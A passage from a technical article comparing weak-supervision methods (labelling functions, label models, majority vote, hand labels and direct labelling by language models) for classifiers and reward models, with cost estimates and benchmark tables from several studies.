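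Li, Zhang and colleagues tested these steps separately. The second column shows the average over the six tasks in this section's first table. The third shows the marriage task, where the functions cover only 26% of examples. "Using unlabelled examples" includes self-training and similar methods, and applies both to examples the functions don't cover and to those whose labels were dropped.

| Steps added to ordinary training | Average accuracy, six tasks | F1, marriage task |
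|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.22 |
| Dropping doubtful labels and relabelling | 84.1% | 0.24 |
| Dropping doubtful labels and using unlabelled examples | 83.4% | 0.53 |
| All three | 84.5% | 0.53 |
| Gold labels for the whole training set | 94.3% | not available |

On the six tasks, dropping and relabelling gave 90% of the total gain, so the uncovered examples could add little. An end model trained with gold labels for only the covered examples scored less than 2.5 points below one trained with gold labels for all examples. Wrong labels were therefore a much bigger problem than missing ones.

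Missing labels matter more when coverage is low. In tests with fewer functions, using unlabelled examples added up to 16 points over dropping and relabelling alone. The researchers recommend trying unlabelled examples when coverage is below about 35%. Even then they don't always help, because on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news topics, gold labels for 10% to 20% of the examples worked nearly as well as gold labels for all of them.

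One risk of self-training is that the end model's confident mistakes become training labels. If the model has learned that long, polite replies are not refusals, it will also give that label to the long, polite replies that no labelling function covers.

### Stopping in time and finishing with gold labels

A team has to decide when to stop training, and if it has no gold labels to spare, it may try to use weak labels for this too. With random errors that works. If a share e of the labels in a two-class task is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will agree with them at a rate of

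e + (1 − 2e)a.

When models are scored against binary labels of which 30% are wrong at random, a model that is 90% accurate scores 66% and one that is 80% accurate scores 62%, so the better model still scores higher. If the errors are systematic, a model that reproduces all of them can get the highest score.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested several training methods on eight tasks with WRENCH's labelling functions in *Weaker Than You Think*. When they used weak labels to choose the settings and stopping point, the end models were barely better than the weak labels, and no better than models with randomly chosen settings. Using a few gold labels per class for these choices usually made the end models clearly better.

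Gold labels can also improve the model directly if the team trains on the weak labels first and then continues training on the gold ones. Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that more complicated methods barely beat this simple one, even with only five gold examples per class and even when those methods also ended with training on gold labels. Gold examples that contradict the weak labels are especially useful because they reduce the bias the model has learned from the rules. The refusal team should therefore include some long, polite refusals in this last round and keep others aside to test whether the model now recognises them.

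In their work on BoxWRENCH, Zhang and colleagues count weak labels as useful only if a model trained on them, with or without the final round, clearly outperforms a model trained on the gold labels alone.

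## How the method compares with majority vote, hand labels and direct labelling by a language model

Majority vote is simpler than fitting a label model, and a team needs neither if it can label enough examples by hand or have a language model label them all. These options do better than the early papers on data programming suggest. Majority vote is hard to beat on average, and a few hundred hand labels can replace the labelling functions on easy tasks. A language model can now label a million short texts for roughly $1,000.

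### Label models against majority vote

In *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested 83 methods on 14 classification tasks. Most of the methods were different pairings of a label model with an end model. Each of the six label models, including majority vote, gave the best result on at least one task. Some margins were tiny, as on news topics, where Dawid and Skene's method scored 88.20% and majority vote scored 88.15%. Majority vote and MeTaL had the best averages, so Zhang and colleagues recommend trying those two first.

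Wu and colleagues scored the combined labels on the same 14 tasks, without an end model. The average score, which mixes accuracy and F1, was 65.0 for majority vote, 65.5 for MeTaL and 69.0 for their hyper label model, the network trained in advance on artificial data. The 2016 model averaged 60.6 and FlyingSquid 59.6, both worse than majority vote.

One task, predicting people's income from census records with 83 labelling functions, distorts these averages. Majority vote scored 22.2 on it, MeTaL 51.1 and the hyper label model 56.1. Without this task, MeTaL's average falls below majority vote's (66.6 against 68.3), and the hyper label model's lead over majority vote shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.7.

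The table shows the ten text tasks. Votes per example is the number of functions multiplied by their average coverage, which comes from Guan and colleagues.

| Task | Functions | Votes per example | Majority vote | MeTaL | Hyper label model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and diseases | 33 | 2.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| Question types (TREC) | 68 | 1.7 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 59.8 |
| YouTube spam | 10 | 1.6 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
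| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 26 | 1.5 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 52.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 8 | 1.5 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Relations between words (SemEval) | 164 | 1.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 5 | 1.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 9 | 0.9 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Text-message spam | 73 | 0.5 | 84.0 | 57.7 | 84.1 |
| Marriages | 9 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 51.6 |

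The hyper label model is clearly better than majority vote on the three tasks with the most votes per example, and within 1.5 points of it on the rest. MeTaL also beats majority vote on those three tasks, but scores 26 points below it on text-message spam, where messages get an average of 0.5 votes each.

This fits the theory that learned weights help when functions often vote on the same examples and differ widely in accuracy. Suppose five independent functions vote on every example, the two classes are equally common, and the functions' average accuracy is 66%. If all five are 66% accurate, majority vote is right 78% of the time and no weighting can improve on it. If one is 90% accurate and the other four are 60%, majority vote is right 79% of the time. The correct weights give the best function more weight than the other four combined, which raises accuracy to 90%.

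If each of those five functions votes on a random 10% of examples, the correct weights improve accuracy on the labelled examples by only about 1.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in WRENCH with artificial labelling functions. The label models' scores differed more as the functions' accuracies became more unequal. The scores became closer as each function voted on more examples, presumably because a majority vote is usually right when there are enough votes.

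Where weights could help, the label model still has to estimate them well. In the BoxWRENCH tests, Zhang and colleagues trained end models on each label model's output and then on some gold labels. The table gives F1 for the task on unfair contract terms and accuracy for the other two. The voice command task is to sort requests to a voice assistant into 18 types.

| Source of the weak labels | Contract terms, 200 gold labels | ChemProt, 100 gold labels | Voice commands, 127 gold labels |
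|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.582 | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.572 | 61.0% | 79.7% |
| Snorkel | 0.557 | 61.7% | 81.1% |
| FlyingSquid | 0.352 | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| No weak labels | 0.347 | 50.4% | 75.3% |

Majority vote came first or tied for first on all three tasks, though its lead over Dawid and Skene's method and Snorkel was within the variation between runs. On contracts and voice commands, FlyingSquid's labels helped very little, since the model did about as well with gold labels alone. A likely cause on the contracts is that FlyingSquid's assumption about how often labelling functions vote on each class fits badly when one class dominates.

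Dawid and Skene's method did well in BoxWRENCH but averaged only 44.5 in Wu and colleagues' comparison. On a news task with four topics, it scored 26.6%, close to chance, while majority vote scored 81.4%. The two studies used different tasks, and BoxWRENCH's final training on gold labels may hide the effect of some bad weak labels. A team should therefore start with majority vote and switch to a label model only if it does better on their own gold labels.

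Majority vote has a clearer weakness in tagging, where every word in a sentence gets a label, for example to mark the names of people or diseases. It ignores how neighbouring words' labels depend on each other. In WRENCH, a label model that uses both the neighbouring labels and the text had an average F1 of 66.3 over eight tagging tasks, against 64.4 for majority vote.

### How many gold labels make the functions unnecessary?

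Training on gold labels for the whole training set usually beats training on weak ones, but the gap varies widely between datasets. On ChemProt, the best of the WRENCH methods reached 61.6% accuracy, while a model trained on gold labels for all 12,861 examples reached 89.8%. On YouTube spam, the best weak method scored slightly higher than gold labels, at 98.0% against 97.5%, though choosing the best of dozens of methods by test score inflates the weak-label results.

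Few teams can label everything, so it is more useful to compare the method with training on a small gold set. Zhu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had used hundreds or thousands of gold labels to choose training settings for their weakly supervised models. Models trained directly on those gold labels did better than the weakly supervised ones in almost every case.

They then reduced the number of gold labels. The main weakly supervised method was COSINE, a self-training method that was among the best available. With fewer than five gold labels per class, COSINE did better than training directly on the gold labels. With ten per class, direct training was ahead on three of the four tasks that classify whole texts. On tasks about the relation between two things, direct training often needed 10 to 20 per class to get ahead. For tagging names, it needed 50 labelled sentences on one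 task and 400 on another.

This result uses ten labels per class, which means 20 labels for film reviews and 100 for ChemProt. People often describe it as "50 labels are enough", but the total depends on the number of classes.

COSINE used its gold labels only to choose settings, so it got less out of them than it could have. A fairer comparison trains on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones. Zhang and colleagues reran this comparison for BoxWRENCH and got results close to Zhu and colleagues' own:

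| Task | Gold only, 5 per class | Weak then gold, 5 per class | Gold only, 50 per class | Weak then gold, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 76.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 76.7% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Film reviews | 63.0% | 79.4% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| Question types | 60.3% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt | 42.0% | 57.3% | 70.7% | 73.7% |

With five gold labels per class, the labelling functions add 5 to 21 points. With 50 per class, they add at most 3 points, and nothing on three of the five tasks.

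### Crossover points on harder tasks

The BoxWRENCH paper argues that these tasks are too easy to be a fair test, since most have few classes and need little expertise. It measures the crossover point, the number of gold labels at which a model trained only on gold labels catches up with the best model that also uses weak ones. The crossover was below 200 labels on four of six older tasks but above 1,000 on two of the new tasks. One of these sorts messages to a bank into 77 types of request, and the other sorts product reviews into 31 categories.

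| Task | Gold labels | Gold only | Weak then gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Bank messages | 500 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Bank messages | 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Product reviews | 363 | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Product reviews | 1,451 | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Product reviews | 5,805 | 79.0% | 79.2% |

A crossover point does not show how large the advantage is before it. On the bank messages, the functions give an 18-point advantage when the team has 250 gold labels. On the product reviews, the advantage is less than 3 points at 363 labels and less than 1 point at 1,451, so a high crossover there matters little in practice.

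The two studies' results also differ less than their label totals suggest. A thousand labels across 77 types of request is only about 13 per class, which is within the range that Zhu and colleagues found. Tasks with many classes need more gold labels in total, which is a good reason to write labelling functions for them.

The crossover count also leaves out the roughly 250 labelled examples that people read before writing the bank functions. The gold-only model didn't train on those examples. Its accuracy rose by almost 10 points between 500 and 1,000 labels, so another 250 would probably have closed the remaining gap of 1.6 points.

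Writing the functions also takes time. The bank task has 209 of them, which would take around 52 hours to write at the pace of the Snorkel user study (about ten functions in 2.5 hours). Labelling 1,000 messages by hand would take less than three hours at ten seconds each, or 17 hours at a minute each. Simple keyword functions may be quicker to write than those in the study, but a team with no functions yet should probably start by labelling by hand.

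Better functions raise the crossover. Rewriting the ChemProt functions moved the crossover measured by F1 from about 800 gold labels to about 1,600, nearly all of the 1,607 available. The improvement was smaller when measured by accuracy. At 803 labels, a model trained with the new functions was 77.8% accurate, compared with 77.3% for one trained on gold labels alone. The exact crossover is uncertain because the paper's results for gold-only training on ChemProt are inconsistent. In one table accuracy rises from 50% to 82% as labels are added, while in another it stays near 60%.

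The case for functions is stronger on the unfair contract terms. The gold-only model had an F1 of 0.347 even with all 200 available gold labels, against 0.582 with weak labels from majority vote. A random sample of 200 contains fewer than about 20 unfair terms, spread over eight classes, so much of the functions' value may come from finding examples of rare classes. A lawyer could also search for them and label them by hand, but BoxWRENCH doesn't test this.

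Functions are also valuable when a team can reuse them. Zhang and colleagues trained Chinese and Japanese models for the voice commands without writing new functions. They translated the unlabelled commands into English, ran their existing English functions on the translations, and used the labels to train a model in each original language. The crossover was above 1,000 gold labels in both languages. Real use would be harder, because the commands in this collection match one for one across languages.

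Both studies used small end models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. A stronger model usually needs fewer labelled examples, which lowers the crossover. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 prompting method that reached 85.9% accuracy on news topics with four labelled examples in total, while COSINE needed 20 to reach 84.2%.

### Direct labelling and its accuracy

If a language model can do the task from a written description, the team may need neither functions nor a gold training set. Huang and colleagues argue for generated programs mainly on cost, reporting that they are about 500 times cheaper than having the model label each example. But the sums were small even at 2024 prices. Labelling the training sets for all eight tasks with GPT-3.5 cost an estimated $26 in total, compared with 4 cents for the programs. Using the programs saved $3.87 on Yelp reviews but lowered accuracy by 27 points,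 and saved $3.40 on film reviews but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

Guan and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for GPT-4, which labelled examples while proposing keywords for labelling functions. In the table, GPT-4's own label for each example is the majority of ten answers, and these labels were evaluated on about 250 examples per task.

| Task | GPT-4's own labels | Labels from its functions, where they vote | Share of examples covered | End model trained on those labels |
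|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 96.8% | 86.3% | 84% | 89.8% |
| Film reviews | 95.2% | 80.8% | 97% | 80.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 80.3% | 93% | 87.1% |
| News topics | 93.2% | 80.5% | 59% | 81.9% |
| Question types | 78.4% | 86.9% | 40% | 56.5% |
| Types of disease | 67.6% | 59.0% | 50% | 39.5% |
| ChemProt | 57.2% | 75.7% | 30% | 43.8% |

GPT-4's own labels were more accurate than the end model on all seven tasks, by 15 points on average. Part of the gap comes from the end model, a simple classifier that uses BERT's representation of the text. On the question-type and ChemProt tasks, the functions' labels were more accurate than GPT-4's, but only because the functions abstained on most examples, probably including many of the hard ones.

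Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o directly label 250 test examples from each BoxWRENCH task. It did poorly on two specialist tasks, contract terms and ChemProt, but well on product reviews, possibly because it had seen them in training. GPT-4o also wrote keyword functions for these tasks. On the bank messages, its functions covered 98% of examples and were right on 62% of those, while human-written functions covered 58% and were right on 81% of those.

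In *DALL* (2026), Li and colleagues had 27 people label 370 restaurant reviews by hand, with Snorkel or with DALL, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo label the same reviews directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as accurate as DALL and hand labelling, clearly more accurate than Snorkel, and slightly faster than DALL. On 10,000 tweets, DALL reached 85% accuracy sooner than GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's labelling time grew in proportion to the number of tweets. A team can shorten that time by sending many requests at once, so this is a weak objection to direct labelling.

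All of these comparisons use models far behind the current ones, so they probably understate how well direct labelling works now. There seems to be no published comparison of data programming with direct labelling by the leading models of late 2026. A team can check how well direct labelling works on its own task by having a current model label the gold sample it needs anyway.

### The cost of labelling a million items

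The table assumes that a team wants labels for one million short comments and that a programmer costs $100 an hour. It uses the TikTok study's 2026 prices for GPT-5.2 and crowd workers.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd label per comment | 1,000,000 × $0.0832 | $83,200 |
| Ten prompted functions | 10 × 1,000,000 × $0.00108 | $10,800 |
| Direct labelling with GPT-5.2 | 1,000,000 × $0.00108 | $1,080 |
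| Functions written by a programmer | 10 hours × $100 | $1,000 |
| Direct labels for 20,000 comments, then an end model for the rest | 20,000 × $0.00108 | $22, plus computing |
| Ten programs written by a language model | 10 requests | About $1 or less |

Every method also needs a gold sample for checking, which at crowd prices adds about $33 for 400 comments.

At these prices, ten hours of a programmer's time cost about as much as labelling the entire set directly. The team can also have the language model label only 20,000 comments, train an end model on those and run it on the rest. Generated programs are cheaper still, but they save only about $20, which a small drop in accuracy would easily outweigh.

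Direct labelling by a language model costs far more when the texts are longer or the model is more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that a medical document cost more than 30 times as much to label as a YouTube comment. If GPT-5.2's costs rise in the same proportion, labelling a million such documents would cost over $30,000. Another 2026 study reports a cost of 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, which would come to $360,000 for a million short texts. A team that needs labels for hundreds of millions of examples, as LinkedIn did, would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to label them once, even at a tenth of a cent each.

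Programs are easy to read and rerun, and they can label confidential data without sending it to another company. An openly available language model run on the team's own computers also keeps the data private, but its labels are harder to audit.

A team can also label data with a cheap method and use a more expensive model to check the results. *DALL* uses a language model to review the doubtful cases that its functions leave. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a system that finds the names of datasets in humanitarian reports. One model proposes mentions, and a leading language model then accepts or rejects each one in context. These individual decisions replace the statistical combination of votes, and the team pays for the stronger model only on the proposed mentions. The method still needs a gold set labelled by people, partly because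 the second model can't recover mentions that the first one misses.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Where to start | What to check on gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes, and people can label quickly | Hand-label 20 to 50 examples per class and train on them | Whether adding weak labels improves the model |
| Many or very rare classes, and few gold labels | Write functions, train on their labels, then train on the gold ones | Recall for each rare class |
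| Short texts that a language model labels accurately | Have it label a sample and train an end model | Errors within each language, topic or other group |
| Specialist task on which language models do poorly | Have experts write functions and label a gold set | Whether the same hours of hand labelling would do better |
| Functions rarely vote on the same examples | Majority vote | Accuracy where only one function votes |
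| Many overlapping functions of very unequal accuracy | A label model | Whether it beats majority vote |
| Categories change often, or people must audit the labels | Saved programs | Accuracy after every change |
| Rare mentions in long documents | A cheap model to propose candidates and a stronger one to judge them | Mentions that the first model missed |

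## Labelling language-model answers for reward models

To train a reward model, a team needs labels on pairs of answers instead of on single replies. Each labelling function receives a query and two answers, then votes for the first, votes for the second, or abstains. A function that votes for the longer answer might look like this:

```python
FIRST, SECOND, ABSTAIN = 1, -1, 0

def longer_answer(query, first, second):
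    gap = len(first.split()) - len(second.split())
    if gap > 20:
        return FIRST
    if gap < -20:
        return SECOND
    return ABSTAIN
```

Two of the label model's usual assumptions are easier to satisfy with pairs than with refusals. If the team shuffles the answers in each pair, the better one comes first half the time, so the classes are balanced. A function that reverses its vote when the answers swap places is then equally accurate on both classes. Code that compares two scores reverses its vote automatically. A prompted function may not, because language models often favour an answer for its position. The team can prompt the model twice, once in each order, and have the function abstain if the results conflict.

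The end model is the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the first answer is better depends only on the difference between the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the probability that the first is better is 73%. The loss for a soft label is the same as in the refusal task, except that p is now the probability that the first answer is better.

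### The limit set by human disagreement

People often disagree about which answer is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to figures cited in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses reward models.) In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), any two experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed 71.4% of the time across 5,651 pairs.

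People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they did so 59% of the time.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4% agreement between people as a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels, but the limit could be higher. Suppose the same share of people, s, prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two people then agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², so 71.4% agreement means s is about 83%. A model that always chose the more popular answer would match one person's label 83% of the time. If people instead agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same model would match one person's label only 71.4% of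 the time. The limit therefore lies between 71% and 83%, and it is higher for labels that combine several people's votes.

Some preference labels also look like mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of answer pairs labelled by Anthropic's crowd workers. On about 25% of the pairs, the answer that the crowd worker had rejected got the higher average score, even though the models had trained on those labels. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones on 96% of the 500 validation pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported the original label, but on only 16% of the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so the 25% may not all be errors.

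*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges match human ratings less well when two answers are similar in quality or when people disagree about them.

### Rules for length and style

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, tested simple hand-written functions on four datasets:

- HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs. Crowd workers chose the answer that was more helpful and less harmful.
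- MT-Bench is much smaller, with 898 pairs for training and 386 for testing. Most of its labels come from graduate students.
- UB is a version of UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to about 64,000 prompts. Its labels come from GPT-4's overall scores.
- UBP is another version of UltraFeedback. Its labels come from the average of GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities, such as truthfulness.

The researchers compared preferred and rejected answers in a labelled sample and wrote labelling functions based on the differences. For HH-RLHF, they also wrote three functions that vote against answers containing offensive, harmful or vulgar words. These were 57% to 60% accurate but voted on only 1% to 4% of pairs. The researchers left these three functions out for the other datasets, partly because the preferred answers in UltraFeedback mostly contained more such words than the rejected ones.

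The table gives each function's coverage and accuracy on the sample. The last two rows give accuracy over all pairs.

| What the function votes for | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UB | UBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 89% / 52.4% | 95% / 70.0% | 94% / 57.0% | 95% / 67.4% |
| Harder to read | 75% / 52.7% | 69% / 60.5% | 68% / 55.3% | 69% / 57.8% |
| Less varied words | 51% / 53.7% | 62% / 61.7% | 52% / 53.9% | 53% / 63.9% |
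| More positive tone | 84% / 52.4% | 70% / 59.4% | 65% / 55.1% | 65% / 55.9% |
| More numbers | 7% / 53.3% | 63% / 63.5% | 63% / 61.4% | 51% / 71.7% |
| Better match to phrase lists from GPT-4 | 28% / 54.4% | 31% / 58.5% | 32% / 57.5% | 29% / 60.8% |
| Snorkel's combined label | 53.2% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 66.0% |
| Length alone, with coin flips | 52.1% | 69.0% | 56.5% | 66.6% |

On pairs outside the sample, the combined labels were 53.0% accurate on HH-RLHF, 56.6% on UB and 64.5% on UBP. The rules capture very little of what the HH-RLHF crowd workers wanted. Human disagreement can't explain the poor result there, because a reward model trained on 14,472 gold labels reached an F1 of 59.5 on the same dataset.

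### Why length alone beats the combination

The last row of the table shows the accuracy of using the length function's vote and guessing at random when it abstains. On MT-Bench, this gives 0.953 × 0.700 + 0.047 × 0.5, or 69.0%, compared with 67.8% for the label model. On UBP, it gives 66.6%, compared with 66.0%. Both margins are small, but adding the other five functions should have made the label model clearly more accurate than the length function alone. If all six erred independently, the correct weights would give an accuracy of roughly 72% on MT-Bench and 71% on UBP.

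This is probably because several functions partly measure length. A longer answer has more room for numbers, and its vocabulary tends to be less varied because common words such as "the" recur. When the longer answer is worse, these functions tend to make the same mistake as the length function. The label model then treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

The soft labels support this explanation. If errors were independent, the measured accuracies on UBP would justify a confidence of about 96% when all six functions agree, but the label model gave more than 1,000 pairs a confidence of at least 99.9%. More than half of its UBP labels had a confidence of 95% or more. If that confidence were justified, overall accuracy would be at least 74%, but it was 64.5%.

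Hauptvogel and colleagues already had gold labels for the sample, so they could have fitted the weights directly to those labels, as LinkedIn did. When several functions respond to the same cause, such as length, another option is CARE, which treats that cause as a hidden variable.

Weighting the functions better would not fix errors that none of them can detect. None of the functions checks whether an answer is correct. When a user in HH-RLHF asked what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model chose "What year?" over "1867". For a query about accessing the dark web, it chose a long, detailed answer with high confidence, but the person preferred a short one.

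### Adding weak labels to gold ones

Hauptvogel and colleagues trained reward models on gold labels alone, then on the same gold labels plus weak ones. They usually kept only the weak labels with the highest confidence and tried several cut-offs.

| Dataset | Gold labels | F1, gold only | Best F1 with weak labels (number added) | F1 with all weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
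| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| UB | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
| UB | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 58.6 |
| UB | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| UBP | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |
| UBP | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 65.3 |
| UBP | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
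| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

Weak labels helped most when gold labels were scarce. With the smallest gold sets for UB and UBP, the best selection of weak labels gave about 80% of the improvement from having 2.5 times as many gold labels. However, the researchers chose that selection by its test score, so a team should expect a somewhat smaller improvement.

Adding too many weak labels made the reward models worse. On HH-RLHF, UB and UBP, reward models trained with all the weak labels scored within about two points of those labels' own accuracy, however many gold labels were used. Systematic errors should have this effect. The reward model learned the labelling rules, and the far fewer gold labels could not correct it.

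MT-Bench looks like an exception. The researchers had two small language models answer about 24,000 new prompts and used the functions to label the resulting pairs of answers. F1 rose from 71.2 to 78.2, a difference of about 27 of the 386 test pairs. The results also vary widely, from 77.3 with 1,902 weak labels to 72.0 with 2,416. All 13 selections beat the gold-only model, by three points on average, so there is probably some real gain. But all 13 comparisons use the same gold-only score, so an unlucky gold-only run would make every selection look better than it is.

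### Program judges

A language model can write more elaborate functions than these. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 program judges for a system called PAJAMA. Each program scores two answers separately and votes for the one with the higher score. The programs cover structure, relevance, readability, bias, factual accuracy and safety. One counts list items, another measures how many words the answer shares with the query, and a third runs an existing hate-speech classifier.

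The researchers used Snorkel to combine the votes into labels, then trained a small reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2B, on those labels. They trained another on labels from direct judging, in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 compared each pair. The table gives accuracy with direct judging first and programs second. "Same dataset" means held-out pairs from the training dataset, and the last three columns come from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

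| Training dataset | Labelling cost | Same dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | $184 / $0.05 | not reported | 91.9 / 75.0 | 38.4 / 40.6 | 82.3 / 59.5 |
| JudgeLM | $133 / $0.05 | 82.9 / 72.8 | 95.3 / 66.8 | 48.7 / 57.4 | 73.7 / 45.7 |
| PandaLM | $300 / $0.05 | 74.5 / 63.3 | 94.4 / 83.2 | 42.4 / 31.9 | 79.6 / 58.5 |

The programs lost nine of the eleven comparisons, by 10 to 28 points. Both wins were on Chat Hard, which includes pairs where the worse answer looks better on the surface. On Prometheus, both reward models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so that win means little, and the JudgeLM win is more meaningful. The programs cost thousands of times less, but this saves at most $300, which doesn't justify a much worse reward model.

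The programs did better in tests of bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, PAJAMA's choice stayed the same 86% of the time, against 27% to 58% for four language-model judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The programs score each answer separately, so the order should never change the choice. It probably did because a tied score counts as a vote for the second answer. When the researchers added fake references to an answer, PAJAMA chose it 3% of the time, and the language models chose it 50% to 81% of the time. But when they gave an answer gendered wording, three of the four language models chose it less often than PAJAMA did.

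#### The 2026 version

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, rebuilt PAJAMA with a stronger generator and more use of gold labels:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs. Each prompt named one of ten criteria and included ten labelled pairs.
2. The researchers rescaled each program's scores to run from 0 to 1. A program abstains if the difference between two answers is too small, with a threshold that the researchers set using labelled pairs.
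3. They removed near-copies and programs that did worse than chance, then kept the 8 to 21 most accurate programs for each dataset.
4. Snorkel combined the votes. If every program abstained, the system chose at random.

Steps 2 and 3 used 500 gold labels for most datasets and 170 for one. These steps matter, since fifty programs chosen at random averaged 71.4% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the full system. The researchers report that a few dozen labelled pairs are enough, but they varied only the number used to fit the label model. The programs had already been selected using the full set.

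The table compares the programs with direct judging by GPT-4.1 and by Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers dropped ties, as well as pairs on which people strongly disagreed.

| Dataset | Source of the test labels | Programs | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 90.4% | 97.3% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
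| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 67.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |

The programs' main advantage is speed, but few teams building a reward model need labels faster than Gemma 3 4B can produce them. The programs label about 439 pairs per second, while Gemma labels about 30 on a single graphics processor. At that rate, Gemma can label 20,000 pairs in 11 minutes and a million in under ten hours, with no fee to an AI company.

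The programs can also pass uncertain pairs to a language model. This helps when the language model is weak. OLMo-2-7B was 75.0% accurate alone and 80.0% when it judged only the third of pairs with the least certain program labels. With stronger judges, this saves time but lowers accuracy. Accuracy with Gemma 3 12B fell from 87.4% to 83.9%.

Huang and colleagues again trained reward models, this time on 20,000 pairs and with Qwen2.5-3B as the base. GPT-4's labels come first:

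| Training dataset | Labelling cost | Same dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | $364 / $7.21 | 97.2 / 92.2 | 68.4 / 79.3 | 38.8 / 30.0 | 55.7 / 60.6 | 46.0 / 53.4 |
| JudgeLM | $296 / $6.49 | 90.2 / 82.8 | 67.9 / 67.9 | 38.8 / 44.5 | 65.1 / 72.9 | 58.2 / 61.0 |

Reward models trained on the programs' labels now outscore those trained on GPT-4's by about four points on each dataset, averaged across RewardBench. This is mainly because the models trained on GPT-4's labels got worse. In the 2025 experiment, a reward model trained on GPT-4's Prometheus labels scored 91.9 on Chat and 82.3 on Reasoning. Its 2026 counterpart, with a different base model and a third of the data, scored 68.4 and 55.7. Beating such a weak model doesn't show that program labels are better than GPT-4's.

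All four scores on Chat Hard are below chance. On one group of adversarial pairs, the reward model trained on the programs' Prometheus labels was right only 15% of the time, so it had learned to favour the wrong answer. Labels based on surface features could easily cause this, although the model trained on GPT-4's labels also scored only 40% on those pairs.

The bias results are also less favourable than in 2025. The programs' choices changed 12.1% of the time on average, less than those of any of the nine language models tested, but only because swapping the order of the answers never affects the programs. A team can deal with a language model's position bias by asking it twice, with the order swapped. On the other four biases, the programs' choices changed 15% of the time on average, compared with 6% for Gemma 3 12B.

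One advantage of programs is that people can repair them. A coding agent removed bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists, among other changes, and the average across the four biases fell to 9.5%. But answers with added formatting won slightly more often afterwards.

### Choosing correct answers with many verifiers

In mathematics and science, an answer can be correct as well as preferred. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used a label model to find correct answers. Their system, Weaver, treats 33 existing reward models and language-model judges as labelling functions, which they call verifiers. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, writes 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picks one:

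1. Rescale each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then turn them into votes of "correct" or "incorrect" using a threshold.
2. Drop verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote, unless the share of correct answers is also extreme.
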